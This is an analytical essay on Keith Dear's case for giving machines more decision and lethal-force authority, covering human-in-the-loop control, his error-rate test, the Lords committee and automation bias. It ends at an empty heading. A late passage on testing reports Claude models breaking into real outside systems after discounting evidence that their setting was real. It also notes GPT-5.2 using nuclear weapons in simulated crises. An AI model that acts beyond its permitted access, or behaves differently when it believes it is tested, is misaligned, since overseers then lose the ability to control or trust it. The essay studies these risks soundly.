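# Keith Dear on human control, autonomy and trust in military AI systems

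## Keith Dear's career and his first arguments, 2018 to 2020

Keith Dear is a British technologist and former Royal Air Force (RAF) intelligence officer who argues that armed forces should let machines do much of their analysis and make more of their decisions. He first applied this argument to desk work, specifically sorting intelligence reports and drafting advice for commanders. He later extended it to weapons, and holds that withholding authority from a machine is unethical once it makes fewer targeting errors than a human.

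The biography *Keith Dear*, from Clare Hall, the Cambridge college where he is a fellow, lists service in Iraq, three deployments to Afghanistan, and postings to Abkhazia with the United Nations and to Mali alongside French forces. It also lists an exchange with the US Air Force as a specialist on the Russian air force. He took a doctorate in experimental psychology at Oxford, on whether people behave differently when they feel watched, and then advised the Prime Minister on science, technology and defence modernisation. The profile *Dr Keith Dear*, from RUSI (the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank), adds that he worked on the Integrated Review, the government's 2021 reappraisal of foreign and defence policy, and led on space strategy in Downing Street. He remains a group captain in the RAF's reserves.

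Dear also has a commercial interest, because he has worked for one firm that sells decision technology and now runs another. In four years at Fujitsu, the Japanese technology company, he set up and led a £22 million centre whose products included "digital twins" (computer models of real systems) and software for fusing information. He then founded Cassi, an AI strategy start-up, and is its chief executive. His profile at King's College London also lists him as a senior adviser to Fujitsu. He wrote his articles of 2018 and 2019 before he held these jobs, when he was a serving wing commander predicting the redundancy of his own profession.

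### The human and the loop

Military writers describe human control by a person's position relative to the "loop", the cycle in which a system senses something, decides what to do and acts. With a human in the loop, an air-defence battery cannot fire at an incoming missile until an operator approves the shot. With a human on the loop, the battery fires by itself while the operator watches and can veto. With a human out of the loop, the operator switches it on and then neither approves nor supervises its shots. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the battery counts as one even when the operator can veto its shots.

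An operator who approves every shot within two seconds, without knowing why the machine chose the target, is in the loop but has little real control. The phrase "meaningful human control" is meant to address this problem. Article 36, a British disarmament group, popularised it in 2013, and it spread through the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that began in Geneva in 2014. It means that humans must keep enough understanding of, influence over and responsibility for a use of force, but states have never agreed how much is enough. The British government prefers "context-appropriate human involvement", a standard the Ministry of Defence set out in 2022, under which the degree of involvement depends on the system and its use. Live supervision may satisfy the standard in some cases, and limits that a commander sets before launch may be enough in others. The standard can therefore allow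 a weapon to fire when nobody is watching it, which stricter readings of meaningful human control rule out.

Most of what Dear wrote between 2018 and 2020 concerns decision-support systems, which only inform or recommend and leave the decision to a human. The line between support and autonomy is less firm than this definition suggests. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, asks how much more human agency a decision to use force involves when algorithms have gathered, combined and interpreted the data behind it than when a machine carries out the decision alone. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that decision-support tools could change how states weigh violence and lower the thresholds for it.

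### Replacing the intelligence staff

In October 2018 Dear proposed that intelligence officers should "collude in the effort to replace ourselves". His article for the website War on the Rocks, *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed*, gave four reasons. First, analysts could no longer review everything their sensors collected; the US Air Force had recorded some 37 years of video in 2011 alone. Second, machines did not share human limits of memory and attention. Third, people were expensive, and Britain fielded 152,000 active personnel against Russia's 831,000 on a defence budget close to Russia's in real terms. Fourth, rivals were already investing in AI.

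He illustrated the limits of memory with an example from his own service. In Basra in 2005, he came across two insurgents with the same name in different parts of the city and took weeks to realise that they were two men. Software could have used the existing reports to separate and locate them quickly.

Dear wanted the Ministry of Defence to commit to automating 60 percent of its intelligence work by 2025. He first defined that work as collection, processing and analysis, but later replaced analysis with "current intelligence updates", which leaves out most of what a senior analyst does. He relied on consultancy estimates that existing technology could take over 64 percent of data collection and 69 percent of data processing. Those estimates support only the narrower version of the target.

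Dear also expected algorithms to test commanders' judgement against the record of past wars. He thought commanders might end up on the loop, intervening when something went wrong, because human-level processing in the loop would slow everything down. He compared this to "centaur" chess, in which a human and a computer play as a team. For years such teams beat computers playing alone, but by 2018, Dear wrote, the human had started to introduce errors that made the team worse. The Modern War Institute's *Strategic Centaurs* similarly reports that the human adds nothing in fast games, with thirty to sixty seconds a move. That supports Dear where time is short and the goal is fixed. The same essay says machine-led fighting may be appropriate at the lower levels of war but raises moral difficulties at the strategic level.

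Most of Dear's other evidence came from work with a clear output, such as company earnings reports, medical diagnosis and board games. He knew that officers would reply that war is different, and he borrowed an answer from Richard and Daniel Susskind, who write on the future of the professions. The Susskinds found that audiences tend to agree that machines will replace professionals in every field except their own. This explains well why people resist automation, but an officer who objects out of self-interest may still be right that war is different.

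### Making commanders show their reasoning

In 2019 Dear turned from the analysts to the people they serve in *More Science, Less Art*, an article in the RAF's Air and Space Power Review. It starts from the point that nobody can automate a task without first spelling out how people do it. Dear described how he would scan the titles of hundreds of reports on a topic, pick out 30 or 40 on a good day, then set aside 10 or 20 to read properly, looking for whatever fitted or broke a pattern. A machine could learn to do much of that, but only after the officer had said what he was looking for and why.

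Dear wanted the same discipline from commanders. T. E. Lawrence had written that nine-tenths of tactics can be taught from books, while the irrational tenth is like a kingfisher flashing across a pool. Dear complained that officers use such "kingfisher moments" to excuse themselves from giving reasons. In his account, a surprising plan is seldom irrational, because the commander has either estimated the odds differently from the enemy or thought one step further about what the enemy expects, and can explain that reasoning. Failing to give reasons is dangerous when the commander is senior, because a junior officer cannot question a plan that rests on a general's genius without questioning the general. RUSI's *Trust in AI* later reused the kingfisher image. It compared good command, in which people and machines work together and humans know enough to challenge their artificial teammates, to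 a murmuration of starlings.

Dear knew that air forces had wrongly expected certainty before. In the 1990s, American theorists treated an enemy as a body that bombing could blind and paralyse, but the insurgencies in Iraq and Afghanistan showed otherwise. A later doctrine, effects-based operations, asked planners to predict the first, second and third-order consequences of an attack. Staffs treated those predictions as though they were as accurate as the bombs, and in 2008 General James Mattis banned the term from the US command he led. Dear thought Mattis had discarded something valuable, because writing down predictions lets planners find out when they were wrong, which simply embracing uncertainty does not.

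Dear used a case from Afghanistan to show what better data might do. In 2008, headquarters staff judged public opinion from a survey that averaged attitudes over huge regions, although local feuds drove the war. Later village-level research found that aid reduced violence only after twelve months of steady work, and only where violence had initially been moderate. A commander could not have known from the regional averages where to send the money. This is his best evidence for explicit hypotheses, though people designed the studies and drew the conclusions.

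### Four predicted changes

At the end of 2019 Dear brought these ideas together in *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making*, an article for the RUSI Journal. Its abstract lists four ways AI will change decisions in defence.

- **Earlier intervention.** Predictive analytics will let states act much sooner, which Dear calls "cognitive manoeuvre". His air power article gives an idea of what he had in mind: changes in how black-and-white a leader's language is might warn of war before any tank moves.
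- **Humans out of the loop.** Machines will outperform people in more and more domains, and people will remove themselves from the decision as a result.
- **Correct advice that is hard to explain.**
- **More rigour.** In the short term, decision-makers will have to state the mental models behind their choices, so that someone can compare them with the automated analysis.

The second of these goes further than what he had written a year earlier, when commanders were to move onto the loop and keep a veto. It is a forecast about behaviour and does not by itself show that leaving the loop would be wise. There was little evidence for cognitive manoeuvre. Dear conceded in the air power article that support for data-driven influence campaigns, a closely related idea, was limited to correlations and inference from other research.

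Dear's predictions of rigour and of unexplained advice conflict. He had objected to generals who ask others to trust their genius without giving reasons. Relying on a machine whose correct answers nobody can follow requires the same trust, and leaves staff officers just as unable to challenge the advice. But a machine can build up a measured record over thousands of trials, which few generals ever could. Dear's position therefore depends on accepting a good record in place of a reason.

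Dear described the difficulty himself in a 2020 interview with Dominic Nicholls of the *Telegraph*, which Nicholls reposted on his own site as *Artificial intelligence 'could be worth a thousand Napoleons' to the military*. Dear said Western armies had been trying to build a human form of artificial intelligence since the Prussian staff system of the early nineteenth century. The Prussians kept losing to the French, who relied on a gifted commander. Instead of waiting for another Frederick the Great, they divided the work of a headquarters into narrow specialist jobs so that ordinary officers could produce reliable decisions. "That's what we're trying to do with AI," he told Nicholls. The comparison works for the division of labour but less well for explanation, since a Prussian chief of staff could ask any of his officers how they had reached an answer.

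Dear's second example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which in 2016 beat Lee Sedol, one of the game's strongest players, with moves no human had considered. He imagined a similar system in a strategic headquarters before a war. The system recommends something equally strange, and nobody can see how it got there, but wargaming suggests that it is usually right. Dear asked, "Do we risk lives?" but did not answer. He returned to the question in later evidence on trust.

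Dear also makes a darker argument in the interview, drawing on his training as a psychologist. If human decisions follow from inputs in a roughly predictable way, an adversary's AI can learn a particular commander's weaknesses and exploit them by framing information in a certain way or sending too much of it. This is a reason both to distrust unaided human judgement and to worry about commanders who take their picture of the battle from a screen.

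### Can a machine reason like a commander?

Two articles in strategic studies journals reject the idea that machines will outperform commanders at command. Johnson bases his argument on the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of decision-making by the American officer John Boyd. Armies usually read it as advice to go faster, but Johnson stresses the "orient" step, in which people make sense of what they see through culture, experience and new information. He doubts that machine learning can do this in war, where the enemy reacts and small events can have very large effects. Hunter and Bowen (2023), in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general*, argue more bluntly that command needs abductive logic, while machine learning has only inductive logic, and that more data or computing power cannot change this. Their notes repeatedly cite Dear's RUSI Journal article.

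Induction goes from observed cases to a general rule or to the next case. Johnson describes it as inference from general rules, which is closer to deduction. Abduction goes from a puzzling fact to the explanation that would best account for it. Johnson's article gives a good example of abduction. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites reported five incoming American missiles. The system raised an alarm, although Johnson says it issued a launch directive. A program that had learned from past cases to connect such signals with launches would have reported an attack. Petrov asked what else could explain the reading. A real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar had confirmed nothing. He correctly reported a false alarm, as the satellites had detected sunlight reflecting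 off clouds.

Part of Petrov's reasoning is easy to write as arithmetic. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the reading equal the odds before it, multiplied by this ratio:

P(five missiles reported | attack) ÷ P(five missiles reported | fault)

If an attacker would almost never send only five, while a faulty satellite might well report five, the ratio is small and the alarm counts as evidence against an attack. A computer can do that calculation, but the harder part of abduction is thinking of the possible explanations, and engineers knew in 2018 that they had no general method for it. Datanami's *U.S. Pursues 'Abductive' Reasoning to Divine Intent* (2018) describes an American military research programme to build an engine that would generate "explicit alternative interpretations of events" from conflicting and possibly deceptive sources. Its backers saw the lack of a method as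 an engineering problem, but Hunter and Bowen think it is permanent.

AI progress has gone against Hunter and Bowen on that point. Large language models, which are a product of machine learning, can take a set of contradictory reports, generate several rival explanations, identify the evidence that would distinguish them, and change the ranking when that evidence arrives. AI systems have also proved mathematical theorems that specialists had left open for decades, which involves guessing and discarding ideas as well as deduction. Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates multiple courses of action for a military staff. Hunter and Bowen treat "machine learning" and "narrow AI" as the same thing, but the two are no longer equivalent. Johnson more carefully confined his argument to narrow systems,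 such as Siri, and granted that an artificial general intelligence could complete the whole OODA loop without a human.

His objection about evidence has held up better. Predictions get worse where data is scarce, and there is no data on nuclear war, so a machine would have to learn from simulations. Unlike a mathematical proof, which a computer can check, a forecast of an enemy's reaction can't be checked until the enemy reacts, and a wargame is only as good as its designers' guesses about that enemy. This matters for Dear's 2020 question, in which wargaming was the only source of reassurance. Even at Go, computers' superiority proved less secure than it had seemed. Hunter and Bowen cite a 2023 news report that an amateur beat a leading Go program by exploiting a blind spot that another computer program had found. An enemy would search for similar blind spots in a military system.

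Relying on human commanders also carries risks. Johnson says that intuition depends on experience and memory, and admits that it brings biases and blind spots. Experience is also a form of data, and any one officer has very little of it. Dear had made much the same point in 2019, when he described military judgement as habits and biases built up in previous conflicts. Practitioners seem to expect something between the two positions. The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) drew on interviews with British defence practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI. It concluded that AI is likely to reshape command posts and military identity, but not steadily, and that the obstacles include technological limits and legal accountability.

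Johnson also lists questions about the purpose of a war that better inference would not settle, such as which national interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should de-escalate. Dear says little about these questions in his air power article. He asks commanders to state their assumptions and logic openly so that subordinates can challenge them.

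## When a machine should be given authority to use lethal force

In 2023 Dear extended his argument from advice to weapons, saying that armed forces should decide whether a machine may use lethal force by comparing its mistakes with those of the people it would replace. He made this case in evidence to a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems on 20 April, and also on a podcast from Janes, a defence intelligence publisher. He was then at Fujitsu but told the committee he was speaking in a personal capacity.

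### The error-rate test

In the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), a peer asked Dear whether any level of risk is acceptable. Dear said the answer is always yes, and explained how to test whether a machine lowers the risk. Testers first put people through a scenario, for instance in a simulator, and count their false positives (treating a non-target as a target) and false negatives (failing to recognise a real target). Dear calls this baselining. The testers then put the machine through the same scenario. If both of its error rates are lower than the humans', Dear said, "it would be unethical not to delegate authority to those machines".

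On the podcast Dear imagined an armoured vehicle whose cameras and software look for the enemy by the cues a soldier would use, such as shape and shadow, within rules of engagement that commanders have set beforehand. The software cannot always explain why it picked out one object and ignored another. Dear answered that a soldier under fire cannot either, so all that matters is whether the soldier or the software makes fewer errors. He thought this applied to planned strikes as much as to snap decisions.

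Dear also expects pressure from the courts. A grieving parent might sue the Ministry of Defence for not delegating the decision to a machine, using statistics to show that their child would probably have lived if it had. On the Janes podcast he said this was as likely as a lawsuit over a decision to delegate. He cited no case, but Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary on the committee, said he already knew the complaint: "Had you done this in a war-fighting situation, my son would have lived". A lawsuit is therefore plausible, though that doesn't make delegation right. The parent would still have to convince a judge that the measured error rates applied to the battle in question.

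### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a force encounters 1,000 people, of whom 900 are civilians and 100 are combatants.

| | Humans | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate on civilians (false positives) | 5% | 2% |
| Civilians wrongly engaged | 45 | 18 |
| Error rate on combatants (false negatives) | 20% | 10% |
| Combatants missed | 20 | 10 |

In this case, Dear's rule requires delegating the decision to the machine. Anyone who wants to keep a human making the decision has to justify 27 more wrongful engagements and ten more missed combatants who may go on to kill someone.

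The rule doesn't cover cases where one error rate improves and the other gets worse. Suppose the machine still errs on 2% of civilians but misses 30% of combatants. Wrongful engagements fall from 45 to 18, while missed combatants rise from 20 to 30. Designers can easily produce this result, because recognition software usually scores each object and treats it as a target if the score is above some threshold. With a higher threshold, the machine wrongly engages fewer civilians but misses more combatants. Somebody has to decide how many missed combatants are worth one civilian life, and no simulator can measure that.

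A machine with a low error rate can still wrongly engage many civilians if it is used more often. If its speed and low cost lead the force into ten times as many encounters, it meets 9,000 civilians and wrongly engages 180 of them, four times the original human total. Kenneth Payne, professor of strategy at King's College London, gave the House of Lords committee a reason to expect more encounters. He said that machines will do new things as well as replace soldiers, and that a swarm of 10,000 drones has no human equivalent. There is therefore also no human baseline to compare such a swarm with.

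The proportion of civilians matters too. In a city with 990 civilians for every ten combatants, the same machine would engage about 20 civilians and nine combatants, so more than two-thirds of its victims would be civilians. It would still pass the test, because human soldiers would engage about 50 civilians and eight combatants. The test only compares the machine with soldiers and does not establish that either should be shooting.

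The amount of testing needed depends on how rare the errors must be. About 600 civilian encounters each for the humans and the machine would usually be enough to tell a 2% error rate from a 5% one. Showing that an error is very rare takes many more trials. If a machine errs with probability *p*, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, testers need enough trials that a machine with exactly that error rate would complete them all without an error only 5% of the time. That requires about 3,000 error-free trials, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs. The trials must also resemble the battlefield, and they can stop doing so when an enemy changes tactics. In Dear's example, an enemy starts putting anti-aircraft weapons on hospital roofs, and a rule that hospitals are never targets no longer settles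 whether one may be attacked.

*REBAR* (2026) is a benchmark for judging whether autonomous systems are ready for military tasks. Its developers ran an agent through simulations drawn from 215 different set-ups. The agent did poorly at leaving targets near civilian bystanders unmarked, even in set-ups that ranked low for ethical difficulty, and the developers concluded that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely. The tests produced a clear limit on use, which supports Dear's belief in measurement. They also show why testers should look beyond the average, because an overall error rate could have hidden the failure.

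Testers can also only include situations that they think of. Harry Kemsley, the host of the Janes podcast, described a young man who ran at a patrol with a metal toy gun. The soldier in front walked up to him, cuffed him round the ear and sent him away. One good decision doesn't show that soldiers usually get this right, which is a reason to measure them, but the example illustrates how much a scenario has to contain for the measurement to be meaningful. Later in the conversation, Dear said that people do not understand human thinking well enough to be completely confident about what they are handing over, and admitted that this ran counter to his own argument.

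### Outcomes, rights and judgement

Enemark told the same committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that supporters of autonomous weapons generally promise better outcomes, while opponents usually insist that only human moral agency can restrain weapons enough. Dear's test concerns outcomes, but several of the people who questioned him thought that the law and morality of war also depend on how someone reaches a decision.

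Payne objected that international humanitarian law contains two conflicting moral logics. One is that everybody has a right to life, and the other sometimes involves weighing numbers of deaths against each other. He said people often fudge the difference, and he saw no straightforward way to code it into a machine.

In the invented example, the 18 civilians whom the machine wrongly engages need not be among the 45 whom the soldiers would have engaged. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, about 17 of the 18 would have been safe with human soldiers. The machine kills fewer people, but a person who starts from rights will ask what justifies killing those 17. Dear did not answer this in the session. He could have replied that the machine cuts each civilian's risk from 5% to 2%, so every one of them has a reason to prefer it beforehand. That is a good reply if the risk falls for everyone,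 but it fails if the machine is worse than soldiers at recognising, say, farmers carrying tools, because their risk then rises so that other people's can fall.

Payne also suspected that the public would hold machines to a higher standard than people, as it seems to with robotic surgery and driverless cars, although he expected military competition to push the standard down. Dear agreed that a machine's error would probably provoke a more extreme reaction and called this a harder problem than the technical one. When Browne asked about consulting the public, Dear said the task was to lead the debate, not follow opinion. James Black of the research institute RAND Europe, who agreed with Dear that the legal structures were already in place, pointed out that how safe a driverless car must be is a political and cultural choice. Dear's threshold is also a political and cultural choice. A country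 could demand a machine ten times better than its soldiers, but by Dear's argument, waiting for one would lead to more wrongful engagements. In the example, there would be 27 extra for every 1,000 people encountered.

Courtney Bowman of Palantir, an American data software company, objected that a machine's record reduces the decision to numbers, whereas in the just war tradition a decision-maker works through distinction and proportionality. His objection is strongest on proportionality. A commander who wants to bomb an ammunition store beside an occupied house must judge whether the likely civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military gain. Two careful commanders might disagree, and testers would have no agreed correct answer to compare their judgments with. Dear told the House of Lords committee that a machine can be tested on its ability to meet distinction, proportionality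 and humanity. But false positives and false negatives measure only distinction, and he did not say what would count as an error in proportionality.

Bowman also had a commercial interest. He recommended software that finds possible targets and presents them to human decision-makers, which is close to what his employer sells.

Sean Corbett, Kemsley's co-host and a former senior RAF intelligence officer, made much the same point about proportionality on the Janes podcast. He said that before a bomb falls, someone in the loop has to judge whether the concrete military advantage is worth the risk. Dear repeated his complaint that commanders often cannot explain their own reasoning, and cited research which found that the most confident forecasters are the most likely to be believed and also the most likely to be wrong. Corbett agreed that people can be less logical than machines, and recalled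 a commander they had both worked under who refused to look at their assessments because they contradicted his military judgement. But he still insisted that a human must decide how far to use a machine's output. Dear had given good reasons to distrust human judgement, but he had not shown that a machine which recognises targets can also weigh military advantage against risk.

Bowman and Corbett both wanted a person assisted by a machine, so a fair trial would test assisted soldiers as well as soldiers alone and machines alone. The assisted soldiers might do no better than those working alone. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield* describes experiments in which AI-generated information made no detectable difference to people's decisions, for better or worse, though the researchers warned against assuming that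 the same would happen in real combat.

### Who answers for a mistake

Dear told the peers that armed forces don't need a new legal framework for autonomous weapons, because international humanitarian law already governs lethal force. He thought accountability could work as it does for people. When a subordinate does something wrong, investigators ask whether the officer in charge chose the right person and trained them properly. With a machine, they would ask whether the officer had checked its training data and understood its parameters and orders.

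Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former head of the armed forces who sat on the committee, thought that authorising a machine was not comparable to delegating to a subordinate. British commanders delegate legal authority to use force together with a responsibility to use judgement, and he said nobody can delegate either to a machine in the normal sense. The commander is instead "authorising autonomy", and keeps the legal responsibility while relying on knowledge of the machine's capabilities, the risks and the setting. Houghton was not arguing against such weapons, and he questioned the assumption that human involvement is always good. He suggested that senior officers might have to keep the power to authorise large swarms.

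The distinction affects who takes the blame. A corporal who ignores orders can face a court martial, so the corporal and the officer may share responsibility. A machine cannot be held responsible, so more of the responsibility falls on the person who switched it on. Dear responded to Houghton with a list of checks to make before delegating, such as whether engineers have looked for bias in the data and whether the system can flag attempts to deceive it. He still called this delegation, and said that most of what people attribute to trust comes from training and testing. He also accepted that some of the checks were new, which weakens his claim that the old frameworks are enough.

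An audit may also find nobody at fault. Suppose the commander in the worked example makes every check and the machine still wrongly attacks about 18 civilians, as its tests predicted. Dear said only that there would then be "a decision around accountability". Payne thought a government or company might be punished, but asked how restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm to victims, would work if a machine committed a war crime.

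Auditors must also establish who the victims were. Yusef, another of the committee's witnesses, feared that people on the ground would report dead civilians while the weapon's own report recorded a hit on a military base, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. Unlike the designers of a simulator, investigators often don't know who was a civilian after a strike. If they rely on the machine's own records, its error rate will look lower than it is.

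David Whetham, professor of ethics and the military profession at King's College London, gave Dear qualified support at a 2025 session of Parliament's all-party group on AI (APPG AI, *AI in Military and Defence*, 2025). He thought existing law could be sufficient if the armed forces work out how human responsibility operates in practice. If they don't, he said, the law becomes "a comfort blanket rather than a protection". Whetham compared an AI system to a military dog, which acts on its own initiative. Nobody court-martials the dog, and few people would put all the blame on the breeder, but the handler and the commander who deployed it still have to answer for what it does.

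Whetham also appears to have made the kind of comparison Dear wants. BCS, the professional body for computing, reported from the same session that his research found lethal autonomous weapons adhered more strongly to British Army values than British soldiers did, without compromising military effectiveness. The finding adds little weight to Dear's case, because the BCS report gives no design, sample size or figures, and the all-party group's selective record omits the comparison. A reader therefore can't tell whether the soldiers and machines faced the same situations. Adherence to values is also a different measure from the number of civilians wrongly attacked.

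### Control before activation

Under Dear's rule, people exercise control before the weapon is in use. They choose the test scenarios, set the limits, decide whether the results are good enough and switch the machine on. After that, nobody has to approve each shot. The British standard of context-appropriate involvement can allow this, but stricter readings of meaningful human control do not.

How much control a commander has depends on what the commander can foresee. Payne told the House of Lords committee that human control is clearly possible over a nuclear launch, where leaders have about 20 minutes, and impossible over each shot from Phalanx, a gun system that defends ships against incoming missiles. He said the hard cases lie between these two. He also described meaningful human control as the last trench line in a long retreat from keeping humans in the loop. Black gave the example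 of a landmine, which explodes without anyone deciding when. He said people broadly accept landmines in certain bounded situations because they cannot move and respond only to something standing on them.

It is harder to foresee what a weapon will do if it searches a city for targets for several days. The commander who authorises it may know its error rates and still have little idea whom it will encounter days later. Dear's rule would preserve much control only if the authority were limited in time and place, and lapsed when conditions differed from those in the tests. Dear did say that forces retrain people or take them out of action when they produce unwanted outcomes, and that machines are broadly the same, but that correction comes only after someone has noticed the harm.

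### The Lords report and the government's reply

The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, according to *Proceed with caution* (2023) by Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that had itself submitted evidence. The committee's final report, published in December 2023, accepted that Britain might deploy autonomous weapons, but on stricter terms than Dear's. The committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), calls for human control at every stage from design to deployment, particularly over selecting and attacking targets. That is hard to reconcile with a rule that puts the human decision before activation. The committee also wanted a new international instrument to retain human moral agency and prohibit systems that could not comply with the law, whereas Dear thought existing law was enough.

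The government sided with Dear on the law. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) calls international humanitarian law an "effective, proven and technology-agnostic framework". Ministers refused to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons because they feared others would use it as a starting point for a ban. They agreed with the committee that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and promised meaningful human control through context-appropriate involvement. In practice this means testing and training before use, limits and monitoring during use, and investigation afterwards. They thought more autonomy might be appropriate in an engagement at sea or a fast air-defence system than in a crowded city.

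Dear's comparison could be one of the tests before use. But in its answers on control and law, the Ministry of Defence did not accept that a machine's lower error rate creates a duty to give it authority to use lethal force. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting responsibly on military AI* reported that critics thought the reply merely confirmed a course the government had already chosen.

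There is little sign that Dear's evidence shaped either document. Neither the committee's summary nor the government's answers on control, accountability and law mention him or an error-rate test. One recommendation calls for "deterrence by denial" against non-state groups with autonomous weapons, a phrase Dear had used about the same threat in April, but it is a standard term in strategic studies and the committee could have taken it from another source.

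## Trust in machine advice, automation bias and supervision at machine speed

A commander can learn from an error rate how often a machine is wrong, but not why it has just recommended something strange. In 2020 Dear asked whether a headquarters should risk lives on advice whose reasoning nobody could follow. By 2023 he had an answer of sorts, that headquarters already take this risk whenever they obey a general, whose reasoning they can't fully follow either.

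### Explainable humans

On the Janes podcast, Harry Kemsley raised the usual objection with Dear, that intelligence officers trust an assessment because they can see how someone reached it, and nobody can see how a black-box system reaches its own. Dear replied that "before you can have explainable AI, you first have to have explainable humans".

His most vivid evidence came from Michael Gazzaniga, an American neuroscientist who studied epilepsy patients after surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains. In Gazzaniga's best-known test, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. The patient pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with one hand and a shovel with the other. The right half had picked the shovel because of the snow, but only the left half could speak, and it had seen no snow. When Gazzaniga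 asked about the shovel, the patient said you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

Dear described this research accurately in outline. It shows that a person can invent a reason and sincerely believe it. But there were few such patients, and surgery had cut off the speaking half of their brains from the real reason, so the experiment cannot show how often healthy officers make up their reasons.

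Dear was less precise in citing Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who measures the accuracy of forecasts. He gave Tetlock's work on "superforecasting" as the source for his claim that the most confident forecasters are the most likely to be wrong. The nearest finding comes from Tetlock's earlier study of nearly 300 political experts, published in 2005. Experts who explained everything through one big idea were more confident and less accurate than those who drew on several, and the experts with the highest public profiles tended to do worse. These tendencies among pundits don't show that the most confident person is usually wrong. The later superforecasting research gave more reason for optimism about human judgement, because it found that some people forecast well year after year and that training helps. This supports Dear's wish to measure human judgement more than it supports his readiness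 to replace it.

Dear relied on his own experience as evidence that some commanders cannot state their premises. He said that if you ask many senior officers for the logic and data behind an order, the answers "might be less than robust". Sean Corbett's story of the commander who refused to read their assessments is one example, but anecdotes from two former colleagues can't show how common the problem is. Dear also applied the point to himself, wondering whether he had been promoted for being right or for being persuasive.

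It is unfair to demand a perfect explanation from a machine when no general could give one. Explanations are still useful because people can check the claims in them. If a commander says an attack will work because a bridge is intact, a junior officer can check the bridge, even if the commander decided on instinct.

Dear also said that fluent speakers are more likely to be believed but no more likely to be right. He was talking about people, but the point applies even more to large language models, which are fluent about everything and, as he noted, fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, worry that leaders will defer to these models because they seem to deliberate like humans. They go too far in saying that the models have no capacity for judgement, but their worry still holds, because leaders can defer too readily even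 to a capable system.

In his air power article, Dear had expected AI to make commanders state their assumptions, which he saw as a benefit. He later told Kemsley that he had misunderstood how people would react, because the technology exposes flaws in their reasoning that most would rather not see. He now considered this reluctance a major obstacle to adoption. It is also a problem for his own proposal, since the leaders who would have to order that human error be measured have the most to lose from it.

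### Train, parametrise, validate and verify

Payne told the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee that one risk of relying on machines is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Dear thought the word "trust" was misleading. He said that armed forces mostly don't trust the people they delegate to, but "train, parametrise, validate and verify". Engineers, though not Dear, distinguish validation, which tests whether a system can do the job in real conditions, from verification, which checks that it meets its specification.

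| Step | Soldier | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Train | Teach the weapon and the rules of engagement, and see how the soldier copes under pressure | Fit the software to examples, after checking that the data are representative |
| Parametrise | Give orders that limit the area, the time and the targets | Write the same limits into the software, along with how sure it must be before acting |
| Validate | Run realistic exercises | Run realistic trials, including attempts to deceive the system |
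| Verify | Check that the soldier keeps to the orders | Check that the software meets its specification, and keep monitoring it in use |

The comparison between soldiers and machines is useful, but a commander knows things about a soldier that no test has measured. Payne explained that British forces delegate to the lowest possible level because commanders can expect subordinates to think broadly as they do, and the services work hard to instil that shared outlook. An officer can therefore guess what a corporal will do in a situation that no exercise covered. Commanders can't assume that a machine shares their outlook, so they have much less to go on in rare conditions. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) add in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that a system with excellent average accuracy can still occasionally make a mistake that no human would make,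 and that nobody can predict which case will cause it.

A software update can change how a program behaves overnight, whereas a corporal who was reliable in March is probably still reliable in April. If the commander relies on trials of the old version, the force is in effect deploying an untested system.

Copies of a program also share its faults. Suppose 100 armoured vehicles each meet the same odd-looking tractor, and that soldiers and software both mistake such objects for tanks 2% of the time. If 100 soldiers judge independently, about two will be wrong on average, and the chance that more than seven are wrong is less than one in a thousand. If the vehicles run identical software and receive the same image, there is a 2% chance that all 100 are wrong; otherwise all are right. Both forces average two mistakes, so they score equally on Dear's error-rate test, but the force running identical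 software is far more likely to kill many people by mistake at once.

Finally, a system may behave differently in a test from how it behaves in use. Anthropic's September 2026 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during tests after discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. The way testers frame a scenario can also change how a system behaves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play national leaders in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Testers who ran only the open-ended games would have called it cautious. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of the two.

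Even repeating a question can change a language model's answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put each question to eight language models five times, shuffling the answer options. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation. The models ran on a setting that allows random variation, which a military user could reduce, but one successful trial of such a system proves little.

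Dear's four steps can accommodate much of this if forces test each new version, repeat the trials and vary the conditions. Trust then moves from the machine to the people who design the tests and decide when to repeat them. RUSI's *Trust in AI* similarly argues that trust depends not only on performance but also on the inputs, the process and above all the organisation around the system.

### How people use a machine's advice

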